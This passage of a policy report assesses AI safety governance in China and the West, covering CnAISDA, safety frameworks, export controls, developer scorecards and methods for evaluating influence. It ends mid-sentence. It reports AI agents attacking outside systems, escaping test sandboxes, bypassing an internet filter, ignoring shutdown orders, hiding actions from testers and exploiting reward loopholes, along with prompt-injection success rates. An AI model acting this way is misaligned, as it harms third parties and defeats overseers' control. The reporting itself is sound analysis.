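Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed the six safety commitments on 24 December 2024, seven weeks before CnAISDA's launch. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, accept outside oversight and support research on frontier safety. Concordia AI reports that CAICT then asked them to explain by mid-March how they were carrying out the commitments, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety policies as examples.

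In July 2025 the association released a revised version at its own session of the World AI Conference. Five of the promises stayed the same. The sixth now covered preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it didn't define those risks and no longer mentioned AI agents. The seventh, the only wholly new promise, committed companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety, which are the association's own main function.

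Accounts differ on who signed in the second round. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing, while Concordia AI reports that a new website listed five more companies alongside the original 17. Both could be right if the website combined the signatories of the two rounds. If DeepSeek dropped out, CnAISDA's backing was not enough to keep China's best-known AI start-up in a voluntary scheme.

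The website also described 43 ways in which companies were meeting the commitments, but too generally to show what any one company does. Outside counts of what Chinese developers disclose about safety are a better test of whether they have kept the commitments.

At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory produced something more concrete, a framework that sets red lines and earlier warning levels for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against these limits. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, so it isn't a neutral judge of it, but the tests show that the laboratory had a working procedure and used it. Other developers can adopt the framework voluntarily.

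Although the laboratory is a founder of CnAISDA, it doesn't seem to have done this work for the association. Its director, Zhou Bowen, announced the framework at a session that the laboratory helped to organise, separate from the association's. A year earlier, he had argued that safety should improve at the same pace as capability, an idea he called the 45-degree law. At the association's session, Huo, an official at the economic planner, praised the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. His endorsement of a member's idea is a small sign of influence, but one of the few on the public record.

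### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day before CnAISDA's workshop. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety group, quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control at all times.

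DigiChina's *Forum* collects five specialists' comments on the speech. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy, calls it Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January he had raised the same worry about future technologies in general. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer, expected stricter regulation to follow, probably including more tests before companies release their models.

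It is less clear what Xi meant. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi may have had unpredictable AI systems in mind, but not the systems pursuing their own goals that Western researchers fear. Xiaomeng Lu, a consultant on technology and geopolitics, points to a diplomatic motive, since as Chinese models approach the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign governments that it takes the risks seriously.

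CnAISDA's leaders could have influenced the speech. Singer and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the group might be affecting how Xi and other leaders thought about AI. Xi's phrase about always keeping AI under human control closely resembles the norms that Xue's committee published in 2021. But the norms came out five years before the speech, and the phrase had become common by the time Xi used it. Premier Li Qiang used similar words in Shanghai in 2025.

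Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the best-documented briefing on AI, to the party's Politburo in April 2025. His former university is not one of CnAISDA's founders. Three months after the briefing, he publicly warned that AI that improves itself could exceed human forecasts and control. The similarity to Xi's later remarks doesn't prove that Zheng was their source, but it shows that the leadership could have picked up this concern without CnAISDA's help.

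### Rules for AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. It identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. It also says users should keep the final decision. These duties address a real danger, as OpenAI's agents showed that summer. But a requirement to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce because almost any new safeguard would satisfy it.

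The three bodies are connected to CnAISDA. Huo, who endorsed the association, works at the NDRC, and CAICT and CCID could easily have advised the industry ministry. There is no public evidence that they did, and CAICT would be a natural adviser on this subject even without the association.

In July the industry ministry gave a related task to a research centre on industrial information security instead of either of those founders. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the centre was leading the ministry's new benchmark for AI models. The centre planned to cover 31 specific risks and had invited companies and experts to help. The benchmark's first category was content safety, followed by value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Such a benchmark could help identify models that leak data or ignore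 their safeguards, but catastrophic risk doesn't seem to have been its main purpose.

A national standard for agents could have more effect because it would be mandatory. CNA reports that drafting has begun, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expects the standard to be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which explains her choice of subject at least as well as any expert's advice does.

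The September governance framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) prepared with guidance from the CAC, is broader. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, hid their actions from testers, or broke out of a test to intrude on outside systems. It also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

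Loss of control is only one of many risks the framework covers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the framework uses it for everything from biased training data to foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. It calls AI development the first priority and risk prevention the starting point of governance. This combination is typical of Chinese AI policy, which since early 2026 has also pushed for the use of AI in every industry.

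OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, says that 26 research institutes, universities and companies helped write the framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of them, a cyberspace research academy and a CAC technical centre, neither of which is a founder of CnAISDA. Some founders may well be among the others, but a list of contributors would not show which passages they influenced.

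TC260 described a future loss of control in the framework's first edition, in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA launched. In that scenario, AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second edition, in 2025, added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. CnAISDA therefore can't have introduced the idea, though its members may have argued for it as individuals or helped keep it in the later editions.

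The framework is guidance, not law. OhmyNews describes a sequence in which officials turn it into national standards, then industry rules, and finally companies' own procedures. Developers would have to change their conduct only towards the end of that sequence. China has already used the framework in diplomacy. The day after its release, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when asked about American warnings that AI could kill everyone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

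The framework's principle on international cooperation also names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a possible rival for CnAISDA's main role. China and 28 other countries founded it in Shanghai in July 2026. It concentrates on helping developing countries use AI, so the two could divide the work. But as an intergovernmental body, it has a formal standing that CnAISDA lacks.

### Draft export controls

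On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passes any of three thresholds:

- it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output
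- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, according to estimates that ChinaTalk cites, but four had passed the size threshold. The ministries allowed a month for comments on the draft, but exporters immediately had to start registering any transfer of the 40 technologies before making it. So far, this requirement may have served mainly to collect information.

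According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the aims of the controls included preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control. CnAISDA's leaders might have given the same reasons. But the details of the proposal suggest that commercial interests mattered more. It also covers solar panels and gene therapies, and ChinaTalk places the controls on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. The draft would also make it harder for a foreign company to buy a Chinese AI start-up, as Meta had tried to do with Manus in 2025.

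The rules would do little to stop a dangerous model from spreading. They exempt technology that is already public, and the government plans automatic licences for some open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to release large models before the final rules are issued. Anyone inside China could still use a model whose export required a licence.

No public evidence connects CnAISDA to the draft. Xue once advised the science ministry, but the commerce ministry published and explained the proposal. Fu's 2025 article had defended open models as easier to inspect. The proposed exemptions are consistent with her view, but equally consistent with the interests of Chinese companies that have won foreign users by giving their models away.

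### Two accounts from the same conference

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two different impressions of Chinese AI safety, both from visits to the Shanghai conference that July. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thought it had progressed a lot. Foreigners had kept asking where China's AI safety institute was, and he now suspected this was the wrong question. He saw a maturing system of specialised bodies, much like those China uses to govern semiconductors and quantum technology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was building tools to test frontier models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute were working out which risks to test for and how to write them into national and international rules.

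Alvin Graylin heard that developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant information control, such as keeping politically sensitive material out of AI's answers. Laboratories largely did not prioritize the risk of losing control of AI, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. He concluded that foreign governments would have more success proposing joint work against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

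The two men were partly describing different people. Triolo focused on researchers and evaluators, whose skills have clearly grown, while Graylin reported what he had heard from companies and people near the regulators. Both could be right if China now has much more expertise but its developers have changed little. Neither account is a systematic survey, and Chinese participants had reasons to tell foreign visitors what they wanted Washington to hear. Several told Graylin that American limits on chip sales left their laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. That may be true, but it also helps the case of anyone who wants more chips.

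Later events partly support each of them. The September framework gives more space to escaping agents than Graylin's account of the regulators would suggest, perhaps because of the incidents that summer. It also still covers many of the older concerns about content and social order. The industry ministry's benchmark, which lists content safety first, fits Graylin's account well.

Triolo admired the system but pointed out a serious gap in it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors when it tested other companies' models. He saw little public evidence that it could demand access to their models before release, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision. In August 2026, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got past the barriers of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI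 Security Institute. China has testers who could look for such a weakness, several of them in CnAISDA, and a regulator that has made companies wait before, but no publicly known procedure that would oblige the regulator to act on what those testers find.

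## What AI developers did, by outside counts

Skilled testers and a strict regulator may not make a country safer if the companies that build frontier models carry on as before. Developers have made many public promises about safety since 2023, and outside researchers have tried to count how many they kept. Most of these counts record what companies have published, because outsiders can see little else. Decisions that delay a developer's work or cost it money, such as stopping a training run, are rarer but better evidence that it takes a risk seriously.

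### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley Park, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a frontier safety policy by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, said that "in the extreme" the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Four more companies signed later.

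Ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) listed 12 companies with a published policy, or 60% of the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

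The Seoul summit probably sped things up. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and several companies published theirs just as the deadline arrived. But METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September, before any national AI safety institute existed. Europe's code of practice and California's law now call for similar documents, so new policies may result more from them than from the summit.

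The policies also differ in what they commit companies to do. METR found that nine of the 12 policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy had neither, though the British government had presented halting as part of the agreement. A company can therefore publish a policy on time without promising to halt release or development under any conditions.

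### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The Biden administration had earlier secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, watermarking AI-generated images and audio, and protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

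Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

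The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 points out of 30), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3% (four points). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have good security that they choose not to disclose, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence.

The US AI Safety Institute affected some of these scores directly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both through their testing agreements with the institute. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the institute's consortium. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members told one another about risks there. Joining the consortium accounted for a quarter of Apple's total score.

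The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. The early group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. Studies of fiscal councils have the same selection problem.

### A report card for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, grades leading developers twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

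The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew. They judged companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. The earlier scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

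| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade for risk assessment, July | Published safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
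| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions of the scorecard scored lower in July. For the top three, the fall is too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because it lost three hundredths of a point. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military work and brought in a new reviewer, so even the larger falls don't show that a company became less careful.

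The written findings are more useful than the averages. No company had run controlled trials to see whether the graded flagship models made people better at causing harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using its model widely for some time before outside testing finished. It also reported having no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Weeks later, its agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Australian health portal.

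The institute isn't a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a company could reasonably refuse to sign and still test its models well. But the institute publishes its evidence, so readers who distrust the grades can check it.

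### 857 Chinese models

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reported how often nine large Chinese developers publish safety results. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, in The Indian Express, gives the main figures, which cover releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026.

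| What the researchers found | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| All models reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| A published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 results, nine (29%) were out by launch, and the other 22 appeared when people could already use the model. For the remaining 13 models, or 1.5%, the researchers presumably found some kind of disclosure but no result they could tie to that model.

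According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about something like harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model, and it did not apply a main model's result to the model's other sizes and versions. The total includes 741 models meant for products and 116 for research.

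Under these rules, the percentages depend partly on how a company releases its models. Suppose a developer publishes tests of its largest model and releases seven smaller versions on the same day. It would score one out of eight, or 12.5%, but would have scored 100% if it had released only the large model. SemiAnalysis warned against using the shares to rank companies by safety. Many of the 857 models were probably too weak to pose a catastrophic risk, particularly the oldest ones.

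It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding doesn't depend on counting small versions. Outsiders therefore still have very little evidence for judging the models that matter most.

### Tests that nobody publishes

Chinese companies test more than they publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Providers of public services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments deal mostly with political content, discrimination and people's rights, so passing one is little evidence about whether a model could help someone make biological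 weapons. DeepSeek has reportedly also tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and kept the results private.

Others test Chinese models too. CAICT, one of the founders of China's AI safety association, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests found serious risks, but that most of the published results don't name the model. CAISI, the American centre, named the model it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But it seemed to resist hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models.

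SemiAnalysis gave no American figures to compare with the 3.6%, and nobody seems to have counted American releases in the same way, so it doesn't show that American companies are far more open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long safety reports for some of their major launches. But a comparable count would also have to include every size and version of the open models from Meta and Nvidia, and its result might be much lower than those reports suggest.

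The Future of Life Institute's grades are the closest substitute, since the institute applies the same criteria to every company. On risk assessment, three American developers did much better than the Chinese ones. But France's Mistral also failed, and xAI, an American company, only just passed. The gap is therefore clearer between the three leading laboratories and most of the others than between American and Chinese companies.

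### Better scores without lower risk

A Chinese developer could raise its share in the SemiAnalysis count to 100% by publishing a score for offensive language with every model. Readers would learn nothing about whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen. Companies can improve their standing in other counts just as cheaply:

- The Future of Life Institute treats answering its survey as one of its 37 indicators. Its reviewers also gave a little credit to companies that had signed safety commitments but published no policy.
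- In the White House study, eight companies that made no image or sound models still got full marks for watermarking, worth four of the 30 points.
- Meta earned a point there for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

None of this has to be dishonest. Researchers need indicators they can check, and companies respond to what researchers check. But once a score affects a company's reputation, improving the score can become a goal in itself. Bromley and Powell expected means to become disconnected from ends in this way.

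Scores can also miss work that reduces risk. The public knows about the repairs OpenAI and Anthropic made after British and American government tests only because the companies described them. A developer that spent heavily on protecting its weights might sensibly keep the details secret. The institute says it can't assess such spending and has to assume that what companies report is true.

Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker measured how often models exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, though both companies have published safety policies. Nvidia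 has published one too, but attackers who hid instructions in material its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was reading succeeded 94.3% of the time. Such attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so one company's models can vary a great deal.

The tracker has limits. The loophole test used only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan says it funds and controls its public evaluations, but it developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia. A model that doesn't cheat on a task might also still help someone build a weapon. Even so, these results show why a count of policies is a poor guide to how models behave.

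### Pauses and a shelved release

Stopping work is harder to fake than publishing a document. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, covered the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

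Anthropic also slowed down. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

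OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

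Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that the company had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By 19 November, the blogger Zvi's *AI #195* was discussing GPT-6.2 Astra as a new release. Gray Swan's good result for GPT-6.2 is consistent with OpenAI having used the delay to fix the problem, but there is no matching result for GPT-6.1 to compare it with.

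All of these steps count as changed conduct, and they are harder for a company than signing a commitment. A pause delays its next product while competitors keep working. In every case the company acted because of something its own models had done. There is no sign that CAISI, the British institute or any other national safety body asked for a pause or for the release to be shelved. The companies had ample reason to act unasked, since a developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and the loss of its customers' trust.

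Government testers at the institutes may still have privately helped both companies recognise the problem or design a remedy. If so, the companies have not publicly credited the institutes for that help, although they did credit them for the repairs made in 2025.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026, six months before the company's August pause. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

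Semafor gave the reason in the title of its report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company's position has some logic, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies take the lead and the world may be no safer. There is no sign that a national safety body asked Anthropic to keep the pledge or objected when the company dropped it.

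The danger is that every company can make the same argument about the others. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four were among the eight companies that METR had credited in December 2025 with conditions for halting development. A count of published policies would not show this change, since each company still has one.

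Frequent revision makes such promises harder to rely on, although a policy should change as a company learns more about the risks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. A government that planned around the promise to pause in version 2.2 could have relied on it for nine months before Anthropic removed it.

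Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats this as a collective action problem. Everyone benefits from caution, but the company that slows down bears most of the burden. A company is also less likely to slow down if it can't tell how the others will respond. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments file plans with a public authority for what they would do in particular emergencies. Companies that failed to act could lose a bond they had posted.

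In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these developers would stop only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. They didn't say what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A national safety body with access to every developer could help verify a pause, but no existing body has that access.

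In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and that summer it paused some of its work. This suggests that the presence or absence of a pledge is a weak guide to what a company will do. But going without certain training environments for a few weeks is much less disruptive than halting development until new safeguards are ready, which the old policy could have required.

### When a government ordered the delay

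The US government used legal powers rather than advice to hold back models in summer 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos system with added safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend the model under export control rules. CAISI, part of the same department, may well have supplied evidence, but its role in the decision is unclear.

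*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. This is a rare public case of a developer holding back a model so that a government could test it. The government's request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI may have felt pressure to comply because the same government had just suspended a competitor's product.

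## How to tell whether a body changed anything

When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, outsiders could see both what the company did and who had asked for it. Usually they see only the result. A ministry issues a rule or a developer adds a safeguard, and the national safety body says it helped, but nobody outside can check. Evaluators of public programmes have long had the same problem, and some of their methods suit safety bodies well. These methods can't give certainty, but they make it harder for a body to take credit for something that would have happened anyway.

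### Record the starting point

An evaluation needs a baseline, a dated record of what ministries and developers were doing before the body began work. The baseline should cover plans and trends too, since a ministry may start drafting a rule long before anyone outside hears of it.

A baseline matters a good deal when judging CnAISDA, the Chinese network. When it launched in February 2025, 17 Chinese companies had already signed safety commitments, and the standards committee TC260 had described a future loss of control in its AI safety framework. The committee has published a new edition every September since 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second edition went further than the first by warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones and by discussing job losses more fully. A broader third edition in September 2026 was therefore likely with or without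 CnAISDA. Only a passage that the earlier editions and outside events can't explain would be evidence that the network had an effect.

The evaluator next writes down how the body's work should change what others do. For a network without powers, the chain might run like this: its members agree on a proposal, an official with authority reads it, the ministry changes a draft rule, and a developer then tests a model that it would otherwise have released untested. Each link and each of the five levels of action needs an indicator. Without indicators for the higher levels, the evaluation will mostly record speeches and meetings, which are the easiest to produce and count.

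A body should choose its indicators before the results come in. If it tracks twenty measures, each as likely to rise as to fall whatever it does, about ten will rise, and a body that chooses afterwards can report those as successes.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that the next month's World AI Conference in Shanghai would be a test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. They would look at how seriously China's top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The premier opened the conference, and CnAISDA hosted its first plenary session on AI safety, at which the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about AI-aided weapons. The organisers also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, though Concordia AI found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. These results could count as a pass or a fail, because the test had no pass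 mark. A stricter version might have required that, by July 2026, a ministry give a named office the task of testing frontier models.

Predictions of failure need to be just as precise. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* forecast that a planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Countries founded the new organisation on 16 July 2026, and two days later CnAISDA was still hosting foreign officials in Shanghai. But the forecast had no date, so it could still come true.

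### Why comparing countries won't settle it

Economists could learn something about fiscal councils by comparing dozens of countries with and without them, but only ten jurisdictions had an AI safety body by February 2025. Five conditions may affect whether a body without powers succeeds: access, resources, independence, an enforcing partner and a duty on ministries to respond. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and ten bodies can provide examples of at most ten of them.

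All ten bodies also launched within about fifteen months, while models were improving quickly and many developers were writing their first safety policies. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the bodies with everything that happened in that period. When countries adopt a policy years apart, researchers can compare early adopters with countries that have yet to adopt it, but these launches were so close together that they left little room for that comparison.

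Creating more institutes would not make their effects much easier to measure, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. A comparison of thirty countries would still depend on the decisions of a few companies in two of them. The governments that chose strong bodies may also have been the most willing to act anyway, as with older advisory bodies. For now, examining single decisions closely is more informative than comparing countries.

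### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked for his country's auditor general, proposed a method for such cases in 2001. He thought that evaluators of most public programmes could rarely prove how much of a result the programme had caused. They could still ask whether a reasonable person, after seeing the evidence, would agree that it had contributed. His method, contribution analysis, has six steps:

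1. State which change the evaluation is about and what kind of contribution would matter.
2. Set out the chain from the programme to the change, including the assumptions behind each link and the other things that could have caused the change.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists on each link.
4. Write the story that this evidence supports and find its weakest points.
5. Look for new evidence on those points.
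6. Revise the story, and repeat the earlier steps if it is still weak.

In a later article, Mayne set four conditions for a credible claim. The chain must be plausible, the programme must have carried out its planned work, the evidence must confirm the links, and the evaluator must have accounted for other influences.

Suppose the invented institute that wanted hospitals to be able to shut down any AI system within minutes claims success two years later, because most hospitals now have a shutdown switch. An evaluator asks the hospitals why they installed it. If they cite the ministry's guidance, and the ministry's files show that officials took the passage from the institute's draft, the evidence supports the institute's claim. If they say that their insurers demanded a switch, and few had heard of the guidance, then the guidance did not lead to the switches, even if the institute shaped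 it.

Contribution analysis suits small safety bodies because it needs neither a control group nor a large budget, but evaluators can easily write a persuasive story with it. An evaluator who starts from the body's own account will find evidence for it, because most bodies have met officials and most rules resemble advice that someone gave. Sebastian Lemire and two colleagues argued in 2012 that the method gave evaluators too little practical help with rival explanations. One remedy is to have a second person use the same documents to write the best case that the body made no difference.

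### Evidence that could prove the claim wrong

Process tracing deals with rival explanations more directly. The evaluator works out what evidence each explanation would have left and then looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several such tests in a 1997 guide for students, and two are especially useful here.

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If an institute influenced a rule, somebody who worked on the rule must have known of its advice, directly or through others. An evaluator who establishes that nobody did can reject the claim. Finding that somebody did proves little, because officials read plenty of advice that they ignore.

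A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a dated email in which an official pastes the institute's paragraph and says to use that wording. One such email almost proves the claim. Failing to find one weakens it only slightly, because officials often adopt an idea in conversation and leave no record.

Evaluators often have only weak evidence, such as a meeting between the head of an institute and a minister a month before a rule appeared. That meeting makes it slightly more likely that the institute influenced the rule. Several weak clues can add up to a good case if they come from separate sources, but ten newspaper articles that all rely on the institute's press release count as one clue.

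### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each clue should count. Suppose a ministry has issued a new rule and someone claims that a safety body contributed to it, meaning that the rule would have been weaker, later or absent without the body. The numbers below are invented.

Before looking at the evidence, the evaluator puts the chance at 30%. She then notices that the rule uses the body's own categories of risk. She thinks this would be 60% likely if the body contributed and 15% likely if it did not, since the ministry could have found the categories elsewhere. The new estimate is the share of the total probability that belongs to the claim:

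*(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 ÷ 0.285 = 63%*

Next, she finds that a ministry draft predates the body's proposal. This could happen even if the body contributed, because officials may have revised the draft later, so she gives it a 20% chance in that case. She gives it a 50% chance if the body did not contribute. The calculation now starts from the unrounded 63%:

*(0.632 × 0.20) ÷ (0.632 × 0.20 + 0.368 × 0.50) = 0.126 ÷ 0.310 = 41%*

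Together, the two findings raise the estimated probability that the body contributed only from 30% to 41%. An evaluator who had stopped after the first finding would have reported that the body probably contributed.

Multiplying the findings in this way assumes that they are independent once one has decided whether the body contributed. In other words, knowing about the early draft must not change how likely the matching categories are. That assumption fails as soon as the evaluator opens the draft:

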